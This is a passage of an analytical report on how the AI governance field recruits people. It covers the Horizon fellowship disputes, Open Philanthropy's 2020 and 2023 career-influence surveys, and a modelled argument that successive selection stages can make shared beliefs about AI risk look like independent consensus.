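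The fellows clearly worked on a policy that many people in the movement favoured, but the Examiner did not show that they changed it. National security hawks want the same controls for their own reasons, and Banks might have written the same bill with no fellow in his office. Establishing more would require drafts, emails or accounts from other staff.

### Present harms and licences

Critics in the Politico investigation also feared that the network's focus on extreme risks would divert lawmakers from more immediate rules to constrain technology companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had worked on AI policy in the White House, mocked the idea of caring only about a long-term takeover by machines. He asked how likely such claims were to come true and how certain anyone could be about them.

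Effective altruists have written at length on those questions, so it was unfair to suggest that nobody had considered them. The worry about attention is harder to dismiss, because a committee can hold only a limited number of hearings. When the Chronicle asked Zwetsloot whether Open Philanthropy's position biased fellows against short-term needs, he replied that he had run the project independently and that Horizon did not give fellows policy positions. That reply did not cover what the fellows worked on, but elsewhere in the interview he mentioned work on checking AI tools for unfair treatment of different groups and on technology infrastructure in Africa, and a fellow who helped to run the Department of Health and Human Services' programme of free Covid tests and masks. The first example concerns present harms, but Zwetsloot chose the examples himself, and they do not show how most fellows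 spent their time.

The most concrete part of the dispute was about whether companies should need a licence to develop the most powerful AI models. Deborah Raji, a researcher who studies how to audit AI systems, argued that licences would entrench the leading firms, because only some companies could meet the requirements. Several of those leading firms had links to Open Philanthropy. Levine told Politico that the opposite was true, because rules for the most advanced models would impose costs on rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic but not on start-ups and independent researchers. Venkatasubramanian was not persuaded, because he thought any limit on who may work on risky AI would favour today's leaders.

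The law's effect on competition depends largely on where it sets the threshold and what happens to a company that grows past it. As Levine said, a developer well below the threshold would pay nothing and gain a little on its larger rivals. To build a model large enough to compete with theirs, it would have to hire lawyers and safety staff and wait months, all of which would be far easier for OpenAI. Levine is therefore mostly right about firms that intend to stay small, and Raji is mostly right about those that hope to catch up. Neither argument shows whether the added safety would be worth the lost competition.

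### Did the programme screen for beliefs?

Horizon told the Examiner that it does not screen prospective fellows for ideological alignment. Open Philanthropy denied having any say in the screening.

The terms of the first round only partly support these denials. Applicants could qualify through either an interest in the long-term effects of AI or relevant expertise, so an engineer who thought talk of human extinction absurd could apply on technical knowledge alone. "Long-term societal impacts" is also broad enough to cover employment or the balance of military power as well as catastrophe. But Open Philanthropy introduced the programme by saying that managing such impacts was one of its top priorities, and it asked applicants to explain their motivation. Someone who read this carefully would have known which answers it was likely to favour.

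Nearly every fellowship selects for interest in its subject, which is different from testing applicants' beliefs. A charity that trains environmental lawyers, for example, will look for people who care about the environment. In AI policy, however, people disagree about which subjects deserve attention. Many of the field's critics think it is a mistake to concentrate on distant and extreme risks, so a preference for applicants drawn to those risks would exclude some of these critics even if nobody asked what they believed.

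The claim that Open Philanthropy had no role in choosing fellows also fits later rounds better than the first. Levine explained that Horizon's staff worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy when the fellowship began, until they could set up a legal entity. Zwetsloot says he ran the project independently even then, which may well be true. But Open Philanthropy had at least the formal power to influence the first class. People applied to it, it reserved the right to share their applications with outside advisers, and any renewal needed its agreement as well as the fellow's and the host's.

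A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that its fellows hold a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism. This is weak evidence, because the source is anonymous and friendly to the institute. Some fellows have published essays that criticise apocalyptic arguments about AI and oppose burdensome regulation, which is stronger evidence because anyone can read them. The essays rule out a strict test of belief that every fellow had to pass. Horizon could still have preferred applicants with certain beliefs, but that would show only in a comparison of the people it accepted with those it rejected.

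Horizon now advertises well beyond effective altruism. Career offices at Rutgers, Binghamton and the University of Wisconsin circulated its programmes in 2026. The movement's opportunities board also listed the 2026 fellowship under global catastrophic risks, a label that would attract some kinds of applicants more than others.

### Older fellowships

Outside-funded fellowships predate Zwetsloot. AAAS has sent scientists to Congress since the 1970s, and Open Philanthropy cited both the AAAS programme and TechCongress as models. According to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*, its 2026 cohort, the sixteenth, had 15 fellows, and the fellows advise members and committees on subjects including AI, data privacy, export controls and energy.

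These programmes also give an office expert help that the public does not pay for, which is what Stretton objected to. If the practice is wrong in itself, then so are programmes that began long before Horizon. The older programmes also take money from funders with a stake in policy. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other technology companies were helping to fund AAAS fellows who worked on AI in the Senate. Those companies had a more direct financial interest in the result than Open Philanthropy did.

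Horizon has a narrower focus than the AAAS fellowship and relied more on a single donor at the start. AAAS fellows may advise on water, vaccines or satellites, while most Horizon fellows have a background in AI or biotechnology, both of which Open Philanthropy had already made priorities. Horizon also places people in think tanks, including some that Open Philanthropy supported.

The programmes are now linked by funding. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants from Horizon of $240,000 to the TechCongress Foundation and $150,000 to AAAS. Horizon also gave $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group in Washington. Horizon can fairly say that it is helping the whole profession grow, but the grants also make TechCongress and AAAS less useful as independent comparisons.

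### Growth, party balance and the Trump administration

Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows by January 2026 and was training another 35, its largest cohort. It said its cohorts had more than doubled in size since launch, which implies the first had fewer than 18 people. The job advertisement called staff capacity the biggest obstacle to further growth, and money was no longer the main constraint. By the summer, when Horizon was recruiting its 2027 cohort, it had over 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

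The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. With more than 80 fellows in total, this suggests that most went to agencies and think tanks. Hosts have included the conservative Heritage Foundation, RAND and Brookings. The balance is good evidence that Horizon is not partisan, but weaker evidence about views on AI, since members of both parties can worry about the same risks. For example, the offices of Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren wrote joint letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China.

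Most alumni stay in policy or public service, according to Horizon's job advertisement. Horizon selects people who want such careers and are willing to accept the pay, so many of them might have found a way in without the fellowship. Its 100% placement rate also needs careful interpretation, because under the first round's rules people became fellows only once they had found a host, and anyone who didn't find one left the programme. If Horizon still counts that way, every fellow is placed by definition. The rate is more informative if it covers everyone who starts the training.

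Some of these jobs are in the Trump administration, which has publicly turned against effective altruism. In September 2026 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, also report that Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". They interpret the campaign as an attempt to discredit wider anxiety about AI before that anxiety leads to legislation. The officials they quote mainly attacked the movement and its ideas, not Horizon's fellows.

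Horizon has meanwhile kept working with the government. Its call for the 2027 cohort lists the Department of War and the White House among the places where fellows have worked. In August 2026, Horizon held a three-day workshop in Washington with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank. Harvard University (2026) told its students that they would meet senior people from the administration and Capitol Hill at the workshop. Officials who distrust effective altruists may still need people who can explain how an AI model works, and the government employs too few such people to be selective about who trained them.

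## What surveys show about who was recruited and how

Open Philanthropy paid for many of the programmes that led people into AI governance, and also gathered much of the evidence on whether they worked. In 2020 and 2023, its staff asked a few hundred people who were trying to reduce catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had led them there. The answers are good evidence of where these people studied and what they remember as important, but they don't reliably show how many would have done something else without the programmes.

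### Whom Open Philanthropy asked in 2020

Eli Rose and Claire Zabel, who worked on the funder's movement-building grants, ran the first survey between September and November 2020. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that they wanted to learn which efforts had brought people into longtermist work and helped them do more good, so that they could make better grants.

Rose and Zabel looked for people who had come to their notice since mid-2017, knew effective altruism well and seemed to have unusually valuable careers ahead of them, rather than a cross-section of the movement. Advisers in fields such as technical AI safety, biosecurity and community building suggested names. As a rough standard, Open Philanthropy told the advisers to pick people they would want to keep in the field even if that meant forgoing a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation. Rose and Zabel invited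 242 people, and 217 answered. Each respondent received $200, to keep or give away, for a questionnaire that took about three hours.

The attempt to reach recent arrivals only partly worked. The average respondent had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas in 2015, and Rose thinks most of the influences respondents reported date from 2015 to 2018. The results therefore describe the period of Miles Brundage's career guide and FHI's first governance hires, before Horizon, BlueDot's governance course and an independent GovAI existed.

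Rose also sorted respondents by the work they seemed likely to do, with AI policy separate from technical AI safety, other government policy and community building. About 15% of respondents had a clear interest in more than one area, and Rose had to judge where to put them. The published scores for different influences combine all the categories, so they do not show what mattered most to the AI policy group.

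### How respondents divided the credit

Respondents saw a list of 34 organisations, writings, groups and forums connected with effective altruism or neighbouring communities, and rated how each had affected their ability to do good. Open Philanthropy converted the ratings into "impact points", giving an item 1 point for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", and subtracting 1, 3 or 10 for the matching "hindered" answers. Respondents could give each of the two extreme ratings at most three times. If someone ticked two answers for an item, Open Philanthropy averaged them, so "slightly hindered" and "helped" gave (−1 + 3)/2 = 1. An item's score was its share of the points for all items.

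In a second version of the score, staff multiplied each person's points by a secret weight, their best guess at how much good that person's career would do. Suppose one respondent has a weight of 100 and gives 80,000 Hours 10 points and FHI 1, while another has a weight of 20 and gives 80,000 Hours 1 point and FHI 10. The two organisations tie at 11 points each before weighting, but afterwards 80,000 Hours has 1,020 points and FHI 300, or 77% against 23%. OpenAI did much better in the weighted results because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. Rose called the weights very uncertain, and readers who disagree with the funder about which careers are valuable have less reason to trust them.

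Organisations received 60–70% of the credit, books and other writings 20–30%, and groups and forums 10–20%. No single item got more than 10%. The items that did well by several measures were 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, FHI, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Peter Singer and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI.

The figure for organisations is easy to misread because it covers only what was on the list. Before they saw the list, respondents had named up to four factors from their whole lives that had most increased the good they expected to do. Only about half of the 867 mentions clearly had to do with effective altruism or related ideas. The rest included factors such as a supportive family or an open mind. Organisations on the list accounted for roughly 15% of all mentions, and specific people, such as friends and mentors,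 accounted for about 12%.

The list also changed people's answers. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when respondents saw its name, but thirteenth or fifteenth when they had to think of influences themselves. Its staff advised readers to mostly ignore the higher ranking, because the staff had run the survey and knew who had given which answers. Rose also looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about a fifth had named one organisation, book or group as a main factor in their lives, then preferred a different one when shown the list.

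### Famous universities and early starts

*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose 2021) found that 61% of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. Oxford's share of the graduate students is probably inflated because FHI was there, so some people may have gone to Oxford after joining the movement. The share who had been undergraduates at a top 15 university, 44%, is a better guide to where the movement found people. In the general survey of effective altruists the year before, that share was about 15%.

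The movement as a whole was already fairly elite. *EA Survey 2019 Series* found that six of the world's ten highest-ranked universities had each educated at least 1% of its 1,556 respondents. The people the funder's advisers picked out were even more concentrated in top universities. Of these people, 68% had studied science, engineering, mathematics or computing, although the movement's leaders had named government and policy expertise as the skill they most lacked.

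Student groups were concentrated in the same places. Of the respondents, 155 had had some contact with a local group, and between them they mentioned 66 groups. Rose calculated how the groups' impact points divided:

| Groups | Share of points | Share of weighted points |
|---|---|---|
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
| Groups at top-15 universities | 56% | 61% |
| Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

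Groups at four universities received about half of the credit that went to local and student groups. But local and student groups were together a single item on the list of 34, and no item got more than 10% of all impact points, so the groups at these four universities accounted for at most about 5%. Local and student groups did better when respondents answered without the list, coming first or level with 80,000 Hours in the weighted results.

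A fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited, and some said that running the group had drawn them in. The four groups were also older than many others, which gave them more time to produce people the advisers knew. Rose suggested that groups at universities such as Princeton and MIT might achieve much more. That may be right, but the suggestion comes from a survey of people who had already succeeded, many of them at similar universities. A funder who relied on it alone would keep finding recruits in the same few places.

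Open Philanthropy reported that respondents had first heard of the ideas at a median age of 20 and a mean age of just over 21. More than a quarter had heard of them by 18. Another person had played some part in the discovery for 36% of respondents, but no individual had introduced more than two respondents. Rethink Priorities reported that the median age for first getting involved in the wider movement was 24, although people usually get involved some time after hearing of the ideas.

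When staff asked what age would have been best for first hearing of the ideas, the average answer was 16. Many respondents thought that hearing of them before university would have changed what they studied. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that people may remember their younger selves as more receptive than they were, but still took the answers as a sign that outreach in high schools was promising. Only five respondents wished they had heard of the ideas later, but the sample would not have included anyone who heard of them at 16 and wanted nothing more to do with them.

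### The 2023 survey and the fall of FHI

In 2023 the funder surveyed 329 people, including employees of AI companies, staff at policy and technical organisations, and promising newcomers. They named the four most important influences on their careers without a list to choose from. Most of the effects they described date from 2020 to 2022. Asya Bergal published the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, and these are some of the most common answers:

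| Influence | People who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| FHI | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AI Safety Fundamentals online | 5 | 2% |

In total, 60% named at least one organisation or programme that Bergal's team was funding.

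Career advice and student groups got far more mentions than fellowships. GovAI does not appear in the published table, even though the table includes items that only five people named. This is partly because fellowships are small. FHI's 2020 summer fellowship took 27 people, so it could not have matched the 66 mentions of 80,000 Hours, however much it helped each fellow. The counts are a better measure of how many people a programme reached than of how much it helped each person.

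FHI was among the strongest influences in 2020, but only nine people named it in 2023. Much of the difference comes from how the questions were asked. In 2020 respondents saw FHI's name on a list, and someone who had merely found its seminars useful could give it points. In 2023 they had to think of it unprompted and place it among their top four influences. The closest comparison is with the unprompted answers from 2020, when fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents named FHI as a main factor. Answers varied so much that this still put FHI fifth among the organisations, people and writings that staff counted.

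FHI also changed between the surveys. The 2020 answers mostly concern years when it was growing, while the 2023 answers cover its hiring freeze and GovAI's departure. Someone who did a GovAI fellowship in 2022 had no reason to mention FHI. Few respondents mentioned FHI in either year, so the exact size of the fall means little.

### Comparison with the wider movement

Rethink Priorities runs a broader survey that it advertises across the movement. Just over 2,000 people took part in 2020 and more than 3,500 in 2022. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, about half of respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important for getting them involved, while 35% named personal contacts and 35% GiveWell. In Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022*, 58% named 80,000 Hours, 44% personal contacts and 37% groups.

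These percentages are higher than those in the funder's 2023 survey partly because people could tick any number of answers. The order of the answers is more informative. GiveWell was third in the 2020 EA Survey but is missing from the funder's published table for 2023. This makes sense, because many effective altruists mainly donate, and the funder had sought out people pursuing careers in reducing catastrophic risks. Groups and personal contacts mattered most to the most involved people, which fits with university groups ranking high in the funder's results.

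Another part of Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* reports what had most helped respondents to have an impact, rather than what had drawn them in. Personal contacts came first at 39%, followed by the 80,000 Hours website at 37%, while groups were at 26%. The prominence of 80,000 Hours and student groups is therefore not due only to how Open Philanthropy chose its respondents.

Both surveys may still overstate the influence of 80,000 Hours, because it helps distribute the EA Survey and a quarter of the 2020 respondents had followed its link. When Rethink Priorities excluded those respondents, the share who had first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours fell from 12.8% to about 8%, and the share who called it important for getting involved fell to about 45%. Excluding them overcorrects, since people whom 80,000 Hours introduced to the movement are more likely to follow its links.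 The true figures probably lie in between, and 80,000 Hours still ranked first among reasons for getting involved.

One reader of the 2022 results thought Open Philanthropy's spending had also affected them. The reader counted at least $211 million spent on longtermist community growth, and so expected the recruitment routes it funded to bring in a growing share of new members. The reader also suspected that Rethink Priorities had advertised the survey in places that attracted more longtermists than people who only gave through GiveWell. The number of respondents who came through GiveWell had stayed roughly level from survey to survey, though their share fell.

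### People missing from the samples

The funder's own samples have a similar problem, and no one has published a check on how large it is. In 2020 some of the advisers who suggested names worked for organisations on the list of 34. In 2023 the funder found some respondents through organisations that recruit and train people. Bergal also warns that respondents may have thought first of programmes the funder supported because they knew who was asking. She says her team tries to correct for this when it uses the data.

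Respondents also had reasons to be polite. Many of them might seek grants or jobs from Open Philanthropy, and in 2020 its staff could see who had written each response. The staff did try to encourage criticism by telling people that even gut feelings were welcome and by providing a separate anonymous form. Negative ratings still made up less than a tenth of the points for all but a few items. Respondents may have had few complaints, but people with the most serious ones were unlikely to have been invited.

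Rose recognised this and described the 2020 results as mainly data about success stories. A student who left a group after an organiser dismissed their objections, or who took a fellowship and then went into banking, would rarely have appeared in either survey. The results therefore cannot show what share of a programme's participants went on to useful work, or how many people it put off. If a group turned five students into researchers and drove away twenty who might have become good civil servants, only the five would be likely to respond.

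Both surveys also grouped people working on AI governance with biosecurity specialists, technical researchers and community builders, so the overall results can hide patterns within a small field. For example, nine of the 329 respondents in 2023, or 3%, named FHI as a main influence. If 30 respondents worked on AI governance and included all nine, FHI would have been a main influence on 30% of the governance group. The real figure could be much lower, but the published table does not rule this out.

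The field was large enough to survey separately. In late 2022, Rethink Priorities sent its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people it believed knew about longtermist AI governance, and 107 replied. The survey asked about strategy, including which goals funders should support, but not about how respondents had entered the field. The figure of 229 suggests how many people the organisation could identify, though people could qualify without working on the subject full time. People who worked on algorithmic bias or surveillance and had no connection with longtermism were outside the survey's scope, as they were outside the funder's.

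### What people would have done otherwise

In 2023, 60% of respondents named something the funder supported, but some of them might have done the same work without it. For example, if 60 out of 100 respondents named a programme, 36 of them might otherwise have started the same work six months later, which is about the difference Catherine Brewer thinks her Oxford friends made to her. Another 12 might have started two years later, and the last 12 might have spent their 40-year careers on something unrelated. In this example, only 12 of the 100 would have had different careers without the programme. It would have added 36 × 0.5 + 12 × 2 + 12 × 40 = 522 years of work, just over a fifth of the 2,400 years given by counting all 60 careers in full.

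Almost all of that gain comes from the 12 people who would never have joined. If only three of those 12 would never have joined and the other nine would have joined six months later, the programme would have added about 167 years instead of 522. The survey result would be 60% in both cases.

The error can also go the other way, because respondents could name only four influences and might have forgotten a chance remark or small grant that was decisive. Programmes can also substitute for one another. If a student would have found AI governance through either her university group or 80,000 Hours, removing one would not have changed her career, so neither made a difference on its own. But Open Philanthropy funded both, and without its money she might have found neither. Another student might have needed both programmes. Each could then truthfully claim credit for his whole career, and adding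 their claims together would count him twice.

Neel Nanda's account shows how hard these cases are to separate. He had expected to go into finance by default and nearly accepted a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street. He says a call with 80,000 Hours in his second year at Cambridge persuaded him to explore AI safety without first being certain about it, and put him in touch with people in the field. But he already knew some of those people and had not approached them. He had also been reading about these ideas since he was 14, had attended a summer programme and had made friends through the effective altruism group. The call may have been decisive, or one of those friends might have persuaded him a few months later.

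In 2020, Open Philanthropy staff asked respondents whether another event would have had a similar effect if a main influence had been missing. But impact points measure only how much people felt each item had helped. Staff also told respondents to compare themselves with siblings or classmates of similar ability when naming their main factors. This comparison can overstate the importance of a student group, because a person who was unusually altruistic from childhood would probably have taken a different path from their classmates even without the group.

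A fairer test would follow applicants who narrowly won a fellowship place and those who narrowly missed one. GovAI turns away about 19 in 20 applicants, many of them very able, so it would have enough people to compare. If most of those who narrowly missed out were working in AI governance three years later, the fellowship would mainly have saved its fellows time. Neither the funder's two surveys nor alumni tracking includes this comparison.

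### What the funder concluded

Bergal treats the surveys, along with many conversations, as evidence that deliberate efforts make a big difference to people's careers. Her team gave away more than $150 million for capacity building in 2025, over 20 times Sebastian Farquhar's estimate of spending across the whole field of AI safety in 2016. The team's 11 staff make up a third of the funder's capacity for AI grants. Their budget covers much more than governance, including technical training, conferences and support for journalists, and a small part goes to other catastrophic risks.

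Bergal thinks newcomers now enter the field directly more often than they did before 2023, when effective altruism was the more common route. She advises against using the 2023 percentages to decide which programmes work best today, though she expects groups, courses and events to remain effective in general. The 25% figure for university groups mostly reflects the years before students set up separate AI safety clubs on many campuses.

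Speed also matters more now. In 2020 the funder found that its advisers usually noticed people two to four years after those people first heard of the ideas. One of Bergal's readers guessed that half of the people who took up AI safety in the next year would never match AI systems as researchers, and wanted recruiters to spend less on beginners. Another commenter replied that many people, including some university students, did useful work within a year of getting involved. In the same discussion, the worry about falling behind AI seemed to apply much less to people going into policy.

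## How successive stages can select for shared beliefs

Many respondents to the funder's surveys had come through the same few programmes. Critics worry that people who get through such programmes tend to think alike, partly because of how the programmes work.

The four beliefs at issue are that advanced AI may come soon, that it may threaten human survival, that the far future carries great moral weight, and that people should choose careers by expected value, multiplying the good an outcome would do by its probability. A person can hold some without the others, for example by expecting powerful AI within ten years but thinking it will be safe. Someone who holds all four has a strong reason to work on AI governance, so these beliefs are likely to be more common inside the field than outside it. The critics make the stronger claim that the beliefs are common in the field largely for reasons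 unrelated to their truth, and that outsiders therefore should not treat the researchers' agreement as strong evidence.

### Four ways to end up agreeing

Gatekeepers can pick people who already agree with them. They may do this unintentionally and without asking about beliefs, because an applicant who describes a problem the way they do can seem to have better judgement.

People also select themselves. A student who finds talk of extinction absurd is unlikely to apply for a fellowship on preventing it. Others dislike being recruited. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compares outsiders' suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

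After people join, they may adopt the beliefs of their friends and employers without hearing any new reason for them (socialisation), or they may examine the arguments and find them good (persuasion). A group's agreement is good evidence for its beliefs only if its members were persuaded and would have rejected bad arguments.

Several of these often happen at once. At his retreat, the former president of Columbia's effective altruism group heard arguments for prioritizing AI safety from nearly everyone he met, and he wanted to join their community. He later acted as a gatekeeper himself. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes reading-group members who skim the texts, notice their confusion and still leave believing the conclusions. These members might say that the readings had persuaded them.

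A survey of people already in the field cannot separate these explanations, because each predicts a group that agrees. Other evidence could:

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Gatekeepers | Selectors give an application a higher score when the applicant expresses the belief and everything else is the same |
| Self-selection | Applicants hold the belief far more often than equally qualified people who knew of the programme and did not apply |
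| Socialisation | Newcomers move towards the views of whichever group they join, without new arguments, and drift back after leaving |
| Persuasion | Outsiders who study the same arguments change their minds as much as insiders do, and good counterarguments change them back |

Most of these tests require asking people what they believe before they join. A large online course could also randomly assign participants to facilitators with different views. If everyone read the same texts but participants came to agree with their own facilitators, that would point to the facilitators' influence more than to the readings.

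Comparisons with outside experts are difficult because the movement has helped fund surveys of those experts too. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about existential risk, had received money from Effective Altruism Funds and other backers of the movement. Some researchers suspected that this money had influenced the framing of its survey questions. Katja Grace, its lead researcher, replied that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern.

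### How small preferences add up

An invented example shows how strongly a series of stages can concentrate a belief. Suppose 10,000 students hear about AI governance and 10% of them already think AI may threaten human survival. Each stage passes 40% of the students who hold this belief and 20% of the others, and nobody changes their mind.

| | Hold the belief | Do not | Share who hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
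| At the start | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| After one stage | 400 | 1,800 | 18% |
| After two | 160 | 360 | 31% |
| After three | 64 | 72 | 47% |
| After four | about 26 | about 14 | 64% |

If each stage doubles the ratio of people who hold the belief to people who do not, a minority of one in ten becomes a majority after four stages, even if nobody is asked about the belief. If a share *p* hold the belief at the start and they pass each stage at *R* times the rate of the others, their share after *k* stages is *pR*^*k* / (1 − *p* + *pR*^*k*).

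The result depends heavily on *R*. At 1.2 instead of 2, the share after four stages is only 19%. At 3 it is 90%.

A very selective programme can admit believers at twice the rate of non-believers with only slight favouritism. Suppose application scores follow a bell curve and believers score on average about a third of a standard deviation higher, perhaps because their research proposals sound more familiar to selectors. A cut-off that admits half of the non-believers would admit about 64% of the believers, a ratio of only 1.3. A cut-off that admits 5% of the non-believers would admit about 10% of the believers. GovAI's summer fellowship was about that selective in 2023. Applications to the MATS fellowship have grown roughly 20-fold in three years, according to Transformer. More applicants may bring more varied views, but the extra competition also increases the effect of a slight preference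 among selectors.

The model can also overestimate the effect of successive stages, because it assumes that non-believers are at the same disadvantage in each one. Suppose that half of the non-believers find the subject interesting and pass each stage at the same 40% rate as the believers, while the other half drop out at the first stage. Non-believers again pass the first stage at half the believers' rate, and the believers' share rises to 18%. It then stays at 18% however many stages follow, because the remaining non-believers pass at the same rate as believers. Four stages that all test for enthusiasm may therefore raise the believers' share little more than one stage would.

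People also skip stages, as Allan Dafoe did. Few of the GovAI alumni in Christopher Clay's data had done another fellowship first. The 64% figure is for people who went through all four filters, so it would overstate the effect on a field that many entered by other routes.

### How much fifty opinions are worth

An outsider would have good reason to take an answer seriously if 50 researchers had reached it independently. Their agreement would be weaker evidence if they had all learned the subject from the same few books and discussed it with one another, because they might have made the same mistakes.

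Statisticians have a simple way to express this. Suppose each person's estimate is the truth plus an error, the errors all have the same variance σ², and any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*. The average of *n* such estimates has a variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* fully independent estimates has a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judgements:

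*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 50 people and a correlation of 0.3, *m* is 50/15.7, or about three. Recruiting more people of the same kind hardly helps, because averaging cancels only the mistakes that people make separately, not the ones they share. However many people are recruited, *m* can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is 3.3.

Recruiting different people helps much more. If the 50 came from two traditions of 25, with a correlation of 0.3 within each and none between them, they would count for about six independent people. One outsider whose errors were unrelated to everyone else's would add nearly a third as much information as all 50 insiders together.

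The correlation of 0.3 is only an example. Nobody knows the real correlation among AI governance researchers, and it would differ by question. Researchers who share a view of extinction risk may have nearly independent views on a policy such as export controls.

The formula also leaves out the bias from selecting people by their beliefs. In the example with 10,000 students, the share of believers rises to 47% after three stages whether the belief is true or false. For an outsider who knows how the filter works, the 47% is therefore no more evidence about whether the belief is true than the original 10% was.

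### Sempere and the missing arguments

Filters can also remove arguments. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster with the group Samotsvety, explained in 2023 why he was uneasy with very high estimates of the risk from AI, such as an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He wrote that a small and intelligent community had spent years producing arguments that AI was dangerous, while no community had put the same effort into finding counterarguments.

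Sempere quoted colleagues who compared this kind of selection to Christian apologetics. Far more people work full time on defending Christianity than on refuting it, so a newcomer who compares the two sides' arguments may find the defenders better prepared, whether or not they are right. Similarly, a person who hears the case for AI risk and puts the chance at one in a million will usually work on something else rather than spend years in the field arguing against it. The people who leave may include neuroscientists, machine-learning engineers and policy specialists with good reasons for doubt. They might argue badly and lose if pressed on the spot, but do much better if they had years to work on their arguments.

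He thought this also affected how individuals changed their minds. Newcomers tend to arrive with different objections. An experienced advocate can answer each one separately, so all the newcomers may be convinced without anyone having weighed the objections together. He was also suspicious of how often people came to see AI as more dangerous after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area. Separating people from their usual surroundings makes them more likely to accept many kinds of belief, true or false.

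Sempere still put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe at around 10%, and wrote that he was partly reacting to a rationality camp he had attended and the circle around it between 2016 and 2019. His argument is a reason to trust the community's estimates less, but it doesn't establish the right estimate, since the missing arguments might turn out to be weak.

One commenter replied that people had debated AI risk for so long that they had probably found most of the important arguments. Bias in who looks for arguments strongly affects which ones are found first, but it has little effect once hundreds have been found, and readers can judge the existing ones for themselves. This reply is persuasive about objections that any clever reader might think of, but less so about those that require specialist knowledge, because the specialists are among the people who leave. The commenter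 also thought that social pressure outside the community was stronger and discouraged people from worrying about AI takeover, since it sounds like science fiction.

A staff member at 80,000 Hours wrote that many people already allowed for these problems. The staff member had started from the high estimates of people who knew a lot about AI, discounted them, and ended up near 5%. Another reader asked why the answer was 5% rather than 0.1%, and noted that hardly anyone in the community gave an estimate that low. Discounting has a weakness here, because the result still depends on the starting estimate, which comes from the selected group.

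### The filters in practice

Several features of real programmes, including their reading lists, could act as filters, though nobody has measured the pass rates. A sceptic taking BlueDot's 2023 governance course had to get through weeks of readings that mostly argued the risks were real before reaching the debates over policy. The style of the readings may also matter. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites Vael Gates's 2022 interviews with around 100 AI experts. Machine-learning researchers preferred more technical, less philosophical material, so a course that opens with moral philosophy could lose some of them before they formed a view of its conclusions.

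Brundage suggested that readers use their interest in a reading list as a test of fit, which would also select for shared beliefs. Referrals would too, because people are more likely to agree with their friends than with strangers. An organisation that hears of candidates through its staff's friends will get a less varied set of applicants, even if it then picks the best of them. FHI's scholars programme was more open, since many of its scholars had been strangers to the selectors.

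With several independent funders, one programme's preferences might cancel another's. In the invented example, a fifth stage that favoured sceptics by two to one would bring the share of believers back down from 64% to 47%. When one funder supports most of the stages, as Open Philanthropy did, the same preference or mistake can recur at each one. None of this requires a programme to screen for ideology, so the outcome could be similar even if Horizon's denial that it does so is accurate.

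*In group “consensus” could just be selection effects* describes how such a preference might arise in research funding. Its author worries that people judge who should do longtermist research partly by whether candidates have published other arguments "that we agree with". Those arguments are largely qualitative, so the people choosing researchers have few hard results to check their judgment against.

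Dependence on a few funders can also discourage people from voicing doubts. Two researchers who published a critique of existential-risk studies wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over it, including one about whether funders might deny funding to them and their institutions. People who fear that a funder will punish critics may keep quiet even if it has no intention of doing so, which makes the field look more united than it is.

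Even the usual definition of the field excludes some dissenters. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophy paper, points out that many writers define AI safety as work on catastrophic harm from future systems. Under that definition, a researcher who thinks such harm is unlikely and studies biased hiring software does not work on AI safety. Anyone who asks "AI safety researchers" how worried they are will find them worried, partly because the definition leaves out some researchers who are less worried.

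### Ahmed's study of the community

The fullest academic account of these practices is *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, a 2024 paper in *First Monday* by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton. They call AI safety an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge.

Ahmed began the work in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried was giving away large sums. She told Justin Hendrix that she had noticed for years how close-knit the people interested in these ideas were, and wanted to see how the money would affect their influence. She also said that some of the computer science professors who took grants from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund saw them as ordinary research money and did not look into the ideas behind them (Hendrix 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*).

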